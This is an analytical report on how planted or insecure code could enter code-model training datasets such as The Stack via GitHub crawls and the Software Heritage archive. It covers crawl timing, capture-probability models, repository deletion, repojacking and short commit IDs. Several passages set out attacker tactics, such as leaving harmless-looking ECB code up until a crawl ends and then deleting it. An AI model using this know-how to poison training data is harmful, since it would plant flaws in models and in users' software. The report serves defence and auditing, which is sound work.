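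The summaries are unlikely to help an intruder much, because they describe past collections. The crawler names could be somewhat useful to someone who hosts code on their own server, who could search the server's logs for a named crawler to see when it copied the code. But many crawlers identify themselves anyway, so the names add little to what that person can already find out. GitHub users can't do this check, because they can't see GitHub's server logs.

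### Should dataset builders publish their dates?

Publishing the capture time after a crawl can help an investigation, though it can't change what the crawler copied. Suppose a maintainer discovers that an attacker had access to a project from Tuesday to Thursday. If the dataset includes the commit ID and the project's history still exists, the maintainer can check whether the crawler took the altered version. If the owner has deleted the repository, the capture time matters more, because it shows that the code was still public on that date.

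Version 3 would be easier to investigate if it had capture times, as version 2 does. Storing one for each of its 224 million repositories would add less than 2 GB to a 113.7 TB dataset. Hugging Face may not have recorded the times during the crawl, in which case it could add them only to a future version.

Old capture times become dangerous when the next collection follows the same pattern, as Wikipedia's dumps did. The Stack's collections were about 14 months and then 23 months apart, and the method changed each time, so the past dates are of very little use in predicting the next. That would change if Hugging Face began crawling GitHub every quarter in the same order and published exact times.

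The rules for choosing files help an attacker for longer, because builders tend to reuse them. An attacker who has read the documentation knows that the crawler takes the default branch and ignores most forks. But dataset users also need to know these rules, and an attacker could probably guess most of them.

Keeping past crawl dates secret would therefore hinder investigators considerably and protect fairly little, since a repository owner can wait for the crawler without knowing any dates. An intruder could use future dates, and an auditor can wait until the crawl is over, so it seems best to publish exact capture times afterwards and not to announce crawls in advance.

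## How does Software Heritage capture and keep code?

Whether planted code got into The Stack v2 depends on when Software Heritage last visited the repository and what it kept. Inria, a French government research institute, launched the archive in 2016 with UNESCO's support to collect all publicly available source code and its history, and to keep them permanently. According to *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026), the archive held more than 27 billion distinct source files from over 421 million projects in December 2025. It covers most of the well-known code hosts, as well as package repositories such as PyPI and npm, from which programmers install ready-made libraries.

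### From an address to a snapshot

Software Heritage uses the term "origin" for an address it copies code from, such as the web address of a GitHub repository. Its *Listing 47+ million repositories* (2016) divides the copying into three steps: a lister finds the repositories on a host, a scheduler decides which to visit, and a loader downloads them.

Software Heritage's scheduler has far more origins than it can visit promptly. For Mercurial and Subversion, two alternatives to Git, its *swh.scheduler.celery_backend.recurrent_visits module* gives a weight of 49% to origins already visited, 49% to origins never visited, and 2% to those with no recorded update date. The Git settings appear to follow the same split.

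The scheduler orders origins it has already visited by how far the archived copy lags behind the source. It orders never-visited origins by the date of their last update, oldest first, so a project abandoned in 2019 comes before one published yesterday. For Git, the scheduler also seems to choose from a random sample of the list, so a particular visit would be hard to predict even for someone who had read the scheduler's code.

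The loader copies the repository's full history on the first visit and fetches only what is new on later visits. It skips any object larger than 100 MB and fails more often on huge repositories such as Linux. It doesn't check whether the code is good or safe. Software Heritage defends this by arguing that nobody can tell in advance which code will matter, and gives the first version of PHP, released in 1995, as an example.

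Each successful visit produces a snapshot, which records the repository's branches and the commit each one pointed to. The loader also keeps the commits in each branch's history, so it still captures code that was added and deleted between two visits, unless that code was also removed from the history, for example by a force-push.

### One copy of each file

Software Heritage stores each distinct file only once, because programmers often copy each other's files and storing every repository separately would waste a lot of space. It identifies each file by a SWHID computed from the file's content.

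For a file, the calculation is the one Git uses. It takes the word "blob", the file's length in bytes and a zero byte, adds the content, and computes a hash of the result. A file containing only "hello" and a line break gets this identifier:

`swh:1:cnt:ce013625030ba8dba906f756967f9e9ca394464a`

Here "cnt" stands for content, and the last part is the hash. If the file contained "hello world" instead, the hash would begin with 3b18e5. The hash doesn't depend on the file's name, owner or address, so anyone with the same bytes gets the same SWHID. This also makes SWHIDs useful for checking a download.

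Suppose two invented repositories both contain the text of the GPL, a common licence, and nearly the same encryption code:

| Content | In repository A | In repository B | Objects stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the GPL, version 3 | `LICENSE` | `COPYING` | One, shared |
| Encryption code | `cipher.py` | `cipher.py`, with one character changed | Two |

The names "LICENSE" and "COPYING" are stored in the directories, which are objects with their own SWHIDs. A directory's identifier depends on the names and identifiers of its entries, a commit's depends on its directory and on earlier commits, and a snapshot's depends on its branches. Changing one character in a file therefore changes the file's identifier and that of every object that depends on it. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle graph.

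Storing each distinct file only once saves a lot of space. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019) counted 3.98 billion distinct files in a February 2018 copy of the archive and 64.1 billion directory entries pointing to them, or about 16 entries per file.

If an attacker plants the same file in a hundred repositories, the archive stores it once but records all hundred locations. An investigator who finds one copy can search the graph for every other origin that contained it, including origins that have since disappeared.

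### Dated exports

Dataset builders usually work from an export of the graph, which records what the archive held on a given date. The exports contain identifiers and the links between them but no file contents, which users fetch separately. Software Heritage says it produces an export about once a year, and that the process is computationally intensive and not yet automated.

In practice, the gaps between full exports have ranged from three to thirteen months. Software Heritage's *Dataset* lists exports from March 2021, April 2022, December 2022, September 2023 and May 2024, and there was another in August 2024. The September 2023 export, which Lozhkov and colleagues used for The Stack v2, had 34.1 billion objects, and the May 2024 export had 39.0 billion.

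### How far behind is the archive?

In 2018, *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* described the archive as a full and constantly updated mirror of GitHub, but the archive has since fallen behind. In early 2025, Software Heritage put the delay at one to two years and said that most new repositories and recent updates were missing. It planned to cut the delay to days or weeks, but its *Roadmap 2026* reports that GitHub is still growing faster than the archive can take in code, and that the backlog exceeds 140 million origins.

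An older scheduling system used much shorter intervals between visits. A 2019 example in Software Heritage's *swh-scheduler* shows intervals from 12 hours to 64 days for a Git repository. The archive has since moved these visits to the scheduler described above because the older system could not handle so many. The 64-day maximum is therefore a poor guide to how often the archive visits a repository now.

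The best evidence on how often Software Heritage visits origins comes from *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025), which used the August 2024 export. Of the more than 310 million origins in that export, 199 million (about 64%) had been visited at most once. The total includes packages and code from hosts other than GitHub, and there doesn't seem to be a published revisit rate for GitHub alone.

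How much of GitHub the archive holds is also uncertain. For version 2 of The Stack, BigCode found about three-quarters as many repositories in the archive as it had downloaded from GitHub for version 1. That ratio doesn't measure coverage, because the version 2 count leaves out repositories with identical contents and GitHub had grown between the two counts. The figure of 421 million projects doesn't measure it either, because it covers all the archive's sources.

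### Visits on request

Anyone can use a service called Save Code Now to ask the archive to visit a public repository. *Archiving and referencing source code with Software Heritage* (2020) notes that this requires no account or personal information. The requests go into a separate high-priority queue, and Software Heritage says it usually finishes copying the code within a few minutes. Projects can also automate requests so that the archive saves each new release. Through another service, Add Forge Now, people can nominate a whole code host for regular visits.

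These requests bypass the backlog. A researcher can use one to archive the code behind a paper on the day of publication, but an attacker could also use one to choose a capture time instead of waiting a year or more. A maintainer who has just removed malicious code can request a visit to make the repaired version the archive's most recent one, which matters because of how The Stack v2 selected its files.

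### A reverted change and a deleted repository

When a repository disappears from GitHub, Software Heritage deliberately keeps its earlier snapshots. It tells developers that their code will stay in the archive after they delete the repository. If a visit finds nothing at the address, the scheduler waits before trying again.

The Stack v2 used the most recently archived state of each repository. Lozhkov and colleagues don't discuss failed visits, but a failed visit produces no new version to extract, so the last successful one presumably counts as the most recent. This makes reverting a change very different from deleting a repository. In the following invented example, the archive captures the same planted code in two projects:

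| Date | Event | Project whose maintainer reverts the change | Project whose owner deletes the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Archive visits | Planted code captured | Planted code captured |
| 20 March | Source changes | Clean code on GitHub | Nothing on GitHub |
| 1 November | Archive returns | New snapshot with clean code | Repository not found |
| 1 December | Graph export | Latest version is clean | Latest version still has the planted code |

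A dataset built from this export by the same rule would include clean code from the project that reverted the change and planted code from the deleted project. Because that project was deleted, no later visit can replace its March version.

Later versions of the dataset partly corrected this. According to BigCode, version 2.1.0 removed repositories that the archive had recorded as unreachable or private, which suggests that earlier versions had included some. StarCoder2 had already been trained on version 2.0.1. The correction would also miss any repository deleted since the archive's last attempted visit, because the archive would have no record that it was gone.

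Reverting a change helps only if the archive visits the repository again before the export, and the August 2024 figures suggest that it often doesn't. In the example, an export on 1 October would have contained the planted code from both projects.

Reverted code can also enter training data through pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a branch. StarCoder2's training data included many of them. Lozhkov and colleagues took commit IDs from GH Archive, fetched the code for those commits from Software Heritage, and discarded requests that nobody had approved or merged. A harmful change that a maintainer merged and later reverted could pass that filter, because the pull request still refers to the old commits. Other filters might have removed it, and nobody appears to have checked how often this happened.

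### Removing code from the archive

The archive removes code in some cases. Inria is responsible for the archive under French law, and Software Heritage's *Content policy* deals mainly with copyright. Someone who wants code removed must identify themselves, give its exact location in the archive and explain the legal grounds. They must also show that they contacted the original author or explain why they couldn't.

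It is unclear how well this works for poisoned code. Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors* lists "harmful content" as a possible reason for removal, which might cover outright malware. A working program that uses ECB mode is a harder case, because publishing insecure code does not normally infringe anyone's rights.

Software Heritage's *Alterations of the Software Architecture Archive* describes the technical steps for handling a removal request. Staff can hide the material while they consider the request. If they approve it, they list the affected objects, save them in an encrypted recovery bundle, and delete them from the archive's storage, search index and graph. They can also block future visits to the origin.

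Removing one entry from a directory would change the directory's SWHID and the identifiers of every commit and snapshot that contains it. Software Heritage's *Removal algorithm* therefore supports removing whole origins and snapshots, but not individual files. It collects everything reachable from the origin, then keeps any object, such as a shared file, that something outside this collection still refers to.

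If staff removed repository A from the earlier example, its version of `cipher.py` would be deleted, but the text of the GPL would stay because repository B also contains it. If somebody had forked A before the removal and the archive had captured the fork, the commits they share would also stay, and so would `cipher.py`. Removing a planted file therefore requires removing every origin that contains it, including any projects whose maintainers may have copied the file without knowing what was wrong with it.

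Other organisations run mirrors of the archive. When Software Heritage removes origins, its staff email the origins' addresses to these organisations so that they can delete their own copies.

### The archive as a supplier of training data

In October 2023, Software Heritage (2023) published three principles for anyone who wants to train language models on the archive:

- developers must release the resulting models under a suitable open licence, with the documentation and tools needed to use them;
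- they must identify the initial training data precisely, for example by publishing its SWHIDs;
- where possible, authors should have a way to exclude their code before training begins.

BigCode requires anyone training on The Stack v2 to follow these principles, and bulk downloads also require an agreement with Software Heritage and Inria. The requirement to identify the data is the most useful against poisoning, because it lets an investigator check whether a suspicious file was in a training set. None of the three principles covers screening the code for security problems.

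On a mailing list for the software project GNU Guix, Eure (2024) objected to the use of the Software Heritage archive to build language models and asked whether Guix had raised its concerns with Software Heritage.

The archive has since expanded this work through a project called CodeCommons. IEEE Spectrum's *CodeCommons Is a New Project for Open Source Coding AIs* (2025) reported its launch and a two-year plan to build the technology. *From Software Heritage to CodeCommons* (Di Cosmo, 2026) gives its funding as €5 million from France over 32 months. Di Cosmo, who directs Software Heritage, wants the project to collect code, issues and pull requests once for everybody, and to add information about licences and origins. The project also plans to support opt-outs automatically.

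Developers who use the shared collection would have better records of where their code came from, and if one of them discovered a problem, the others could trace it more easily. But planted code that got into the collection could reach all of them from a single capture. Developers who crawl GitHub separately are less exposed to this because their crawlers arrive at different times, and some would miss a repository that was public for only a few days.

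### Why keep deleted code at all?

If an archive removed whatever had disappeared from its source, an attacker couldn't keep a planted version as the archive's latest copy by deleting the original. But this would also defeat much of the archive's purpose. Software Heritage saved repositories from Gitorious and Google Code, which both hosted large numbers of projects, and would have had to discard those copies after the sites shut down.

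Permanent copies also matter to people who need to rebuild old software exactly, perhaps to repeat a scientific calculation, when the original repository is gone. *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (2024) describes the Vault, a service that reconstructs repositories from the archive for this purpose. Researchers also rely on the preserved history. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2023) mentions studies of how vulnerabilities spread between projects and where particular code came from.

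The archive can also preserve evidence of an attack. Software Heritage (2026) notes that code hosts don't record how developers have altered published histories. Rapaport and colleagues could find such alterations in 1.22 million repositories only because the archive still had the earlier snapshots. If the archive deleted code whenever the source disappeared, an attacker could erase the archived evidence by deleting the original repository.

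Dataset builders can leave out repositories that have disappeared, as BigCode did in version 2.1.0, while the archive keeps its copies for investigators. Leaving them out would also exclude a lot of harmless code, since people delete repositories for many ordinary reasons.

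## How long must planted code stay public to be captured?

Software Heritage, like any crawler, can preserve a deleted repository only if it visited before the deletion. A simple model gives rough odds of a visit in time, and measurements of malware on GitHub and in package registries suggest realistic inputs. The odds below are calculated from stated assumptions, not from the records of a real crawl.

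### A single crawl

Suppose a crawl lasts *W* days and visits each repository once, at a random time. If planted code is public for *d* of those days, the crawler captures it with probability

*P* = *d* / *W*

Code that is public for 7 days of a 90-day crawl has a 7/90 chance of being captured, or about 8%. If it stays public for the whole crawl, it is certain to be captured.

The formula assumes that:

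- the repository is on the crawler's list, and the download succeeds;
- the visit is equally likely to come at any moment of the crawl;
- the code is in the newest commit on the default branch for all *d* days;
- all *d* days fall within the crawl;
- later filtering keeps the file.

Real crawlers probably don't visit repositories at random and may work through their lists by age or popularity, but an outsider who doesn't know the order can do no better than treat the time of a visit as random. The list itself matters more, because a repository created after the builder completes it has no chance of being captured, however long the code stays up.

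The assumption that the exposure falls within the crawl is also generous. The last two collections for The Stack were about 700 days apart, so an owner who picked a week at random would have had roughly a 1% chance (7/700) of having the code public when the crawler came.

The crawler takes all of a repository's current files at once, so a repository with 250 planted files has an 8% chance of contributing all 250 and a 92% chance of contributing none. With ten repositories and independent visits, the chance that the crawler captures at least one is 1 − (1 − 7/90)¹⁰, or slightly more than half. Duplicate removal would still leave only one copy of a file that appears in all ten, but planting it in several repositories makes it more likely that the crawler captures at least one copy.

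### An archive that returns

If an archive visits a repository every τ days, the chance that a visit falls within an exposure window of *d* days is *d*/τ, up to a maximum of 1. This assumes that the visits are regular and that whoever plants the code doesn't know when the next one is due. The table compares such an archive with a 90-day crawl and a crawl of about 240 days, which is how long the downloads for The Stack v1 took.

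| Time public | 90-day crawl | 240-day crawl | Archive visiting once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 7 days | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 30 days | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| 90 days | 100% | 38% | 25% |
| 365 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the visits come at irregular times, averaging one every τ days, the chance of capture becomes 1 − e^(−*d*/τ). This makes little difference for short exposures. With visits averaging one a year, code that is public for a week still has a 1.9% chance of capture. But code that is public for a full year has only a 63% chance, because the archive sometimes goes much longer than a year between visits.

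Software Heritage is closer to the irregular case, and no single value of τ describes it well. Because Software Heritage has a backlog, the table overstates the chance of capture for most new repositories unless someone requests a visit.

If a dataset uses only the archive's latest copies, a change that a maintainer reverts must also escape any later visit before the export.

### When somebody else removes the code

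The person who planted the code may intend to leave it up for *d* days, but a maintainer or the platform may remove it sooner. If that happens after *D* days, the exposure lasts for the smaller of *d* and *D*. Assuming that the removal has nothing to do with the crawler's visit,

*P* = average of min(*d*, *D*) / *W*

The average chance of capture can be very different from the typical repository's chance. Suppose ten planted repositories go online on the first day of a 90-day crawl. GitHub removes nine of them after one day and never notices the tenth. The typical repository has a 1.1% chance of capture, but the average exposure is 9.9 days, which gives an average chance of 11%, nearly all of it from the repository that GitHub missed.

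A platform can therefore remove most malicious repositories within hours and still leave a crawler a fair chance of copying some.

### What early deletion gains

If the owner doesn't expect anyone to remove the code, precise timing doesn't improve the chance of capture. Leaving the code up for the whole crawl makes capture certain, while deleting it after a week cuts the chance to 8%. The owner also can't tell when the crawler has visited and delete the code right afterwards, because GitHub doesn't show users its server logs.

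Early deletion does give other people less time to find the code and warn a dataset builder. To compare the two effects, suppose that discovery is equally likely on any day, takes *m* days on average, and always leads the builder to discard the copy. Suppose also that nobody finds the code after its deletion. The chance that the crawler captures the code and nobody discovers it is then

(*d* / *W*) × e^(−*d*/*m*)

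The chance that a crawl captures the code and nobody finds it while it is public is highest when *d*, the time it stays up, equals *m*, the average time people take to find it, or the length of the crawl if that is shorter. In a 90-day crawl, this chance is at most 4% for malware that people usually find within 10 days. For code that would take a year to find, it is 78% if the code stays up throughout and less than 8% if it is deleted after a week.

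So a short exposure makes sense only for code that people would notice quickly. If the code looks harmless, its owner would do better to leave it up until the crawl is over and then delete it, which hides it from later reviewers without lowering the odds of capture. An owner who doesn't know when the crawl ends can wait a year or two.

The model underestimates the attacker's chances in one respect. GitHub can remove a repository without any dataset builder hearing about it, and in that case, discovering the planted code after capture doesn't change the dataset.

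### The race with maintainers

An intruder who plants code in somebody else's project can't choose how long it stays there. If maintainers revert the change after a day on average, a change made at a random time during a 90-day crawl has about a 1.1% chance of being captured.

The more precisely an intruder can predict the crawler's visit, the less time a change must stay public to have the same chance of being captured. If the intruder knew the visit would fall within a particular two-day period, a change that lasted one day would have about a 50% chance of being captured. Carlini and colleagues showed that Wikipedia's timetable gave attackers this kind of information, but code crawls usually have no published schedule.

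Two hijacked packages on PyPI give an idea of how quickly people notice a bad change to a popular project. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), attackers used a stolen access token to publish versions of litellm and telnyx that collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. The first report about litellm came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI quarantined litellm after 2 hours 32 minutes and telnyx after 3 hours 42 minutes. Code that was public for that long would have about a 1 in 850 chance of capture in a 90-day crawl for litellm's exposure, and about 1 in 580 for telnyx's.

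These were package releases, which people notice faster than most commits. Programmers install litellm 15 to 20 million times a week, and downloaded the bad versions over 119,000 times before the quarantine. Far fewer people would run a commit that never reaches a release.

Planted code can stay public for years in an abandoned project. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who took over an abandoned npm package, rpc-websocket, and went unreported for 1,216 days. The package had no active maintainer to remove the code, so the attacker could keep it public for as long as an owner could.

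### How long malicious repositories last

Many malicious repositories on GitHub seem to be active for only a few days. He, Yang and colleagues (2024) searched GH Archive's records from July 2019 to December 2024 and found 18,617 repositories that had probably bought stars (*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*). About 84% of these had less than ten days between their first and last recorded events. By January 2025, 90.42% had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of other repositories with at least 50 stars.

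The researchers couldn't inspect the deleted repositories, but they infer from names that mention cracked software, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots that most were meant to trick people into downloading malware.

If these repositories went offline at their last event, ten days of exposure would give them an 11% chance of being captured in a 90-day crawl. They may have stayed online longer, since a repository can remain up even when nobody stars or changes it. The researchers also mention that World of Code, a large research collection of Git data, holds only a small share of the deleted repositories. Short exposure would explain this, but so might the way World of Code finds projects.

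The study also shows that the owner of a new project can buy stars, so a minimum star count is poor protection against planted repositories.

Malicious repositories lasted much longer in a 2025 campaign that Bae and Yagemann (2026) describe in *Beyond Takedown*. Attackers copied legitimate packages for the programming language Go, added hidden code that downloads malware, and published the copies under new accounts in two waves, in March and May. Bae and Yagemann searched GitHub between March and June and found 2,113 of these repositories, 28.3% of which were gone when checked in June. The true share removed is probably higher, because the searches couldn't find repositories that had already disappeared.

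The researchers also scanned Go's public index, which lists package versions whether or not the repository still exists. They found 2,289 malicious versions, and the repositories behind 69.3% of these were gone by August. The data don't show whether GitHub or the attackers removed them. GitHub took down 684 others only after the researchers reported them.

The two searches had 390 packages in common. GitHub still showed 316 of their repositories in June and 276 in August, so about 87% of those still online in June lasted until August. A crawl between the two checks would very likely have copied them.

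The Stack v3's crawl ended on 7 August 2025, so it probably overlapped with this campaign. Duplicate removal may have discarded many of the malicious copies because they closely resembled the legitimate packages. Anyone with a list of the malicious repositories could look for them in the dataset.

How soon GitHub acts seems to depend partly on who reports a problem and how. In the blog post *I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub*, a developer describes finding suspicious repositories by searching GH Archive for unusually regular updates. The same developer's *What does GitHub’s security team even do?* says GitHub deleted 10,000 of them within hours of the first post but left newly listed ones up for a month. This is one person's account, and a rather angry one. If the month's delay is right, a 90-day crawl would have a 33% chance of capturing each repository left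 up that long.

Malicious code can also stay online in many repositories after an attack is known. In the Shai-Hulud attack, a self-spreading program stole developers' passwords and keys. The security firm Deep Specter later counted 151 repositories still distributing malicious code on 16 June 2026, according to the news site The Record. The count doesn't include how long each had been online.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALTOTAL*, scanned over 120,000 repositories from a list of projects with suspicious stars and confirmed 564 malicious ones that nobody had previously identified. They do not report how long these had been public, but all 564 were still available to download.

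The same researchers set aside another 487 repositories that were openly described as security research, penetration testing or malware collections. Such labels are common. Masud (2024), in *Unveiling A Hidden Risk*, used ChatGPT to classify 35,200 GitHub repositories labelled as for education only, and it classified 9,294 as malicious based on their descriptions. Even working malware can apparently stay public if its owner presents it as teaching material.

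### How long malicious packages last

Detection delays are easier to measure on package registries than on GitHub because registries keep better records of publication dates. Ohm and colleagues studied malicious packages published from November 2015 to November 2019, mostly on npm, PyPI and the Ruby registry RubyGems. On average, someone publicly reported a package 209 days after its publication, and the median was 67 days.

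The gap between these figures comes from a minority of packages that lasted for years. If repositories had the same delays and went online at the start of a 90-day crawl, the median one would have a 74% chance of capture. The average chance would be at least 37%, because half would last at least 67 of the 90 days. The true delays were probably longer, since a study of reported packages leaves out those nobody has found.

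In *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, Duan, Alrawi and colleagues (2020) avoided part of this problem by searching the registries themselves. They found 339 new malicious packages, 20% of which had lasted more than 400 days.

PyPI now acts quickly once it receives a report. PyPI (2025) says it handled 66% of more than 2,000 malware reports within 4 hours that year, and 92% within a day. But these figures measure only the time from report to response, and a package can go unreported for years. *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It was on PyPI from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads.

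Malicious code can also stay public after it is discovered. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, found that some PyPI mirrors keep malicious packages because their software doesn't copy deletions.

The next table applies the model to some of these cases, assuming a 90-day crawl. It treats each measured time as the time a repository stays public, although most of the cases are packages. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) is the source for the npm packages and for the vulnerabilities, which it takes from an earlier study.

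| Case | Measured time | Chance of capture in a 90-day crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked litellm release | 2 hours 32 minutes | 0.12% |
| Hijacked telnyx release | 3 hours 42 minutes | 0.17% |
| 40 npm packages with misleading names, 2017 | 12 days | 13% |
| Median malicious package, 2015–2019 | 67 days | 74% |
| Median vulnerability in a PyPI package | 3 years | 100% |
| Credential-stealing package on PyPI | 3 years 8 months | 100% |

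### Why insecure code lasts longer

Malware has to act on a victim's machine, which gives people a chance to notice it. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found 219 new malicious packages in a three-month search of PyPI. Of the malicious packages it analysed, 94.4% attacked during installation. A user may see an unexpected network connection, and a scanner can look for code that runs system commands or sends files to an outside server.

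Even then, detection is hard because legitimate programs make the same calls as malicious ones. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) identifies this as a basic problem for every tool tested, since each must distinguish what a program could do from what its author intended.

A scanner has even less evidence to work with when code is merely insecure. The encryption library with ECB calls works as described and makes no network connections. Zhao and colleagues' tool examines cryptographic calls, but the researchers confirmed a repository as malicious only when the intent was unmistakable, and a weak cipher mode looks like an ordinary mistake.

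*A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* cites a study in which vulnerabilities in PyPI packages stayed hidden for a median of three years, regardless of severity. These were presumably accidental flaws in packages that people used, so a deliberate flaw in a project with no users could last even longer.

### Does timing matter if nobody notices?

Timing matters little to an attacker who owns the repository and whose code looks ordinary, because they can leave insecure code up for years. Three years of exposure would include at least one complete collection at The Stack's recent pace, so capture would be close to certain if the repository got onto the list. An intruder might also keep insecure code public that long by adding a subtle flaw to a quiet project.

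The objection fails if the code is obvious malware, or if active maintainers read each change. A commit that replaces a secure cipher mode with ECB is much easier to spot than a library that has always used ECB, because Git shows reviewers which line changed.

A repository can also attract attention for reasons unrelated to its code. If an attacker creates hundreds of similar accounts or buys stars, the platform may investigate and remove all of the attacker's accounts and repositories, even if the files look harmless.

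Timing also matters when the attacker wants to reach a particular dataset. Code published five days before the end of a 90-day crawl has about a 6% chance of being captured by that crawl, no matter how long it stays public, and the next crawl may be two years away.

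## Can code change between being listed and being downloaded?

Users of an index-only dataset may download the code years after the builder listed it, and the code may have changed by then. A list of repository names doesn't prevent this. If the list also includes full commit IDs or content hashes, users can make sure they get the code the builder saw.

Split-view poisoning affects only these later downloaders. The builder's own models learn from the copy that the builder made.

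### Four ways to refer to a file

Suppose a dataset lists an encryption library in March, when the library uses a secure cipher mode. In June the owner changes every call to use ECB, and in July somebody downloads the dataset.

If the dataset gives only the repository's name, a user who downloads the code in July gets the ECB version. If it also gives the commit ID, the user can ask GitHub for the March version.

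If the list includes a content hash for each file, the user can retrieve the March version from an archive such as Software Heritage, whatever has happened on GitHub since. If the user downloads the changed file from GitHub instead, its hash won't match the one in the list, and the user can discard it. A self-contained dataset includes the March file, so the user doesn't need GitHub.

| What the dataset provides | Owner edits the code | Owner deletes the repository | Someone else takes over the name |
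|---|---|---|---|
| Repository name | Edited code | Nothing | The new owner's code |
| Name and full commit ID | Original code, while GitHub keeps the commit | Usually nothing | Usually nothing, because the new repository lacks the commit |
| Content hash, used to fetch the file from an archive | Original code | Original code | Original code |
| Content hash, used to check a download from GitHub | Nothing, because the user discards the file | Nothing | Nothing, because the user discards the file |
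| The content itself | Original code | Original code | Original code |

A change made after listing also avoids the builder's checks, because the malware scan, quality filters and duplicate removal all ran on the March version. An attacker who controlled a hundred listed repositories could add the same file to all of them, and users would train on a hundred copies unless they removed duplicates again. No one seems to have tried this on a code dataset, but the order of the steps makes it possible.

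### Abandoned account names

The attacker doesn't have to be the original owner. In the attack Carlini and colleagues describe, the attacker buys expired domains. On GitHub, an attacker could instead register an account name that its holder has given up. A repository's address consists of the account name and the repository's name, so the new holder of the account name can recreate the old address.

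When people rename an account, GitHub redirects the old addresses to the new ones. According to GitHub's *Username changes*, anyone can then claim the old account name. If the new holder creates a repository with the same name as the old one, the redirect stops working and the address leads to the new repository. Security researchers call this repojacking.

The takeover of a GitHub redirect is harder to notice than a domain takeover. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (Schmidt, Gegenhuber and colleagues, 2026) points out that files on an expired domain become unavailable until somebody buys it, which may alert users. A GitHub redirect keeps working until the takeover, so nothing seems wrong beforehand. An account name is also free to register.

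Two studies have estimated how many repository names are open to this:

- Aqua Security's *GitHub Dataset Research Reveals Millions Potentially Vulnerable to RepoJacking* started with 125 million repository names that appeared in GitHub's public events in June 2019. The company checked a 1% sample and found that 36,983 of 1.25 million names, or about 3%, redirected from an account name that no longer existed.
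- Schmidt and colleagues checked 83,632 GitHub repositories that supply libraries to CocoaPods, a tool for building iPhone apps. They classed 5,056 of them (6%) as abandoned.

Aqua Security, which sells security products, counted every redirect from an unused account name without checking whether GitHub would let someone recreate the repository, so 3% is too high an estimate of takeovers that would succeed. But the company counted only addresses that redirect. A dataset may also list repositories whose owners deleted their accounts, and those addresses lead nowhere until somebody registers the account name again. The share of a dataset's names that an attacker could take over might therefore be higher or lower than 3%.

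Neither study sampled a training dataset. If 3% applied to an index of 75 million repositories, that would be more than 2 million repositories, though an attacker would have to register a great many accounts to control a large share of them.

### How GitHub protects old names

Many package managers, the tools that download ready-made libraries, identify a library by its GitHub address. To protect them, GitHub began in 2018 to permanently retire a repository's old address if people had cloned the repository (downloaded it with Git) more than 100 times in the week before the owner renamed or deleted the account (*New tools for open source maintainers*, 2018). According to GitHub's *Username reference*, the protection now also covers repositories with more than 100 uses that week in GitHub Actions, its service for running automated tasks, and repositories that contain an action listed on GitHub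 Marketplace.

Schmidt and colleagues tested this on 236 abandoned addresses that redirected to repositories with at least 100 stars. They registered the old account names and began to create the repositories, but stopped before the last step, which would have broken the redirects. GitHub would have let them take over 186 of the 236, or 79%. Of those 186, 42 redirected to repositories with over 1,000 stars.

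The researchers were surprised that such popular projects had no protection, since they expected a rule about 5,000 downloads to apply. According to GitHub, that rule covers only container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Timing may also explain the lack of protection, because the researchers counted the repository's current stars, while GitHub looks only at the week before the account changed its name. A project may have become popular after that.

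The protection probably does very little for a code dataset. Most listed repositories have never had 100 clones in a week, and being in a dataset wouldn't raise that number much, since each user needs to download them only once. Checkmarx, a security firm, also notes that GitHub retires only the combination of account name and repository name, so anyone can still register the account name. If an account had one famous project and fifty obscure ones, an attacker could recreate the obscure ones.

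Researchers have also found ways around the protection several times. SecurityWeek reports that GitHub fixed one that Checkmarx had discovered.

Dataset users can detect a takeover before downloading anything by comparing a repository's current number with the one in the dataset. GitHub gives each repository a number as well as a name, and both The Stack v2 and The Stack v3 record it. A new repository at an old address has a different number. This check wouldn't reveal an edit by the original owner.

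### Which code datasets leave the download to users?

GHTorrent, an older research database that recorded public events on GitHub, is almost purely a list. Aqua Security took repository names from it. A researcher who used GHTorrent to choose projects and then downloaded them by name would have received whatever was at those addresses on the day of the download.

The largest recent example is NVIDIA's lists for its Nemotron models, which give only the first seven characters of each commit ID. The earlier list that *Constructing a Frontier Code Pretraining Dataset for Fun and Profit* rebuilt has about 623 million files, and the latest adds 146 million.

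Seven characters are too few to identify a commit in Software Heritage, which holds roughly 5 billion commits. Each character has 16 possible values, so there are about 268 million combinations, and on average about 19 commits share each one. The repository name narrows the choice, but the same name can refer to different repositories over time, so the blogger used the name and the characters together.

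Identifying a commit by the first seven characters of its ID nearly always works when nobody is tampering with the repository. In a repository with 10,000 commits, the chance that another commit shares the listed seven characters is about 1 in 27,000. But a short ID offers little protection against an attacker. *How I accidentally took down GitHub Actions* describes how a developer took two minutes to make a second commit whose ID began with the same seven characters as an existing one. Someone who had taken over an abandoned name could do the same, and a user who relied on the short ID could not tell the two commits apart.

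GitHub stopped accepting short commit IDs in its Actions service in February 2021, citing its security guidance (GitHub, 2021). The guidance, as quoted in a bug report from the software project Apache Beam, recommends the full ID because an attacker would need to find a SHA-1 collision, two different inputs with the same hash, to imitate it.

Downloading from Software Heritage instead of GitHub, as the blogger did, avoids most of this danger, because the archive still has the commits it captured before a takeover. But it files repositories by address, so it may also have captured the new owner's commits under the same address. If two commits match, the blogger suggests keeping both or choosing one, for example the later one. Choosing the later commit would favour an attacker, so it would be safer to keep the one the archive captured first, or neither.

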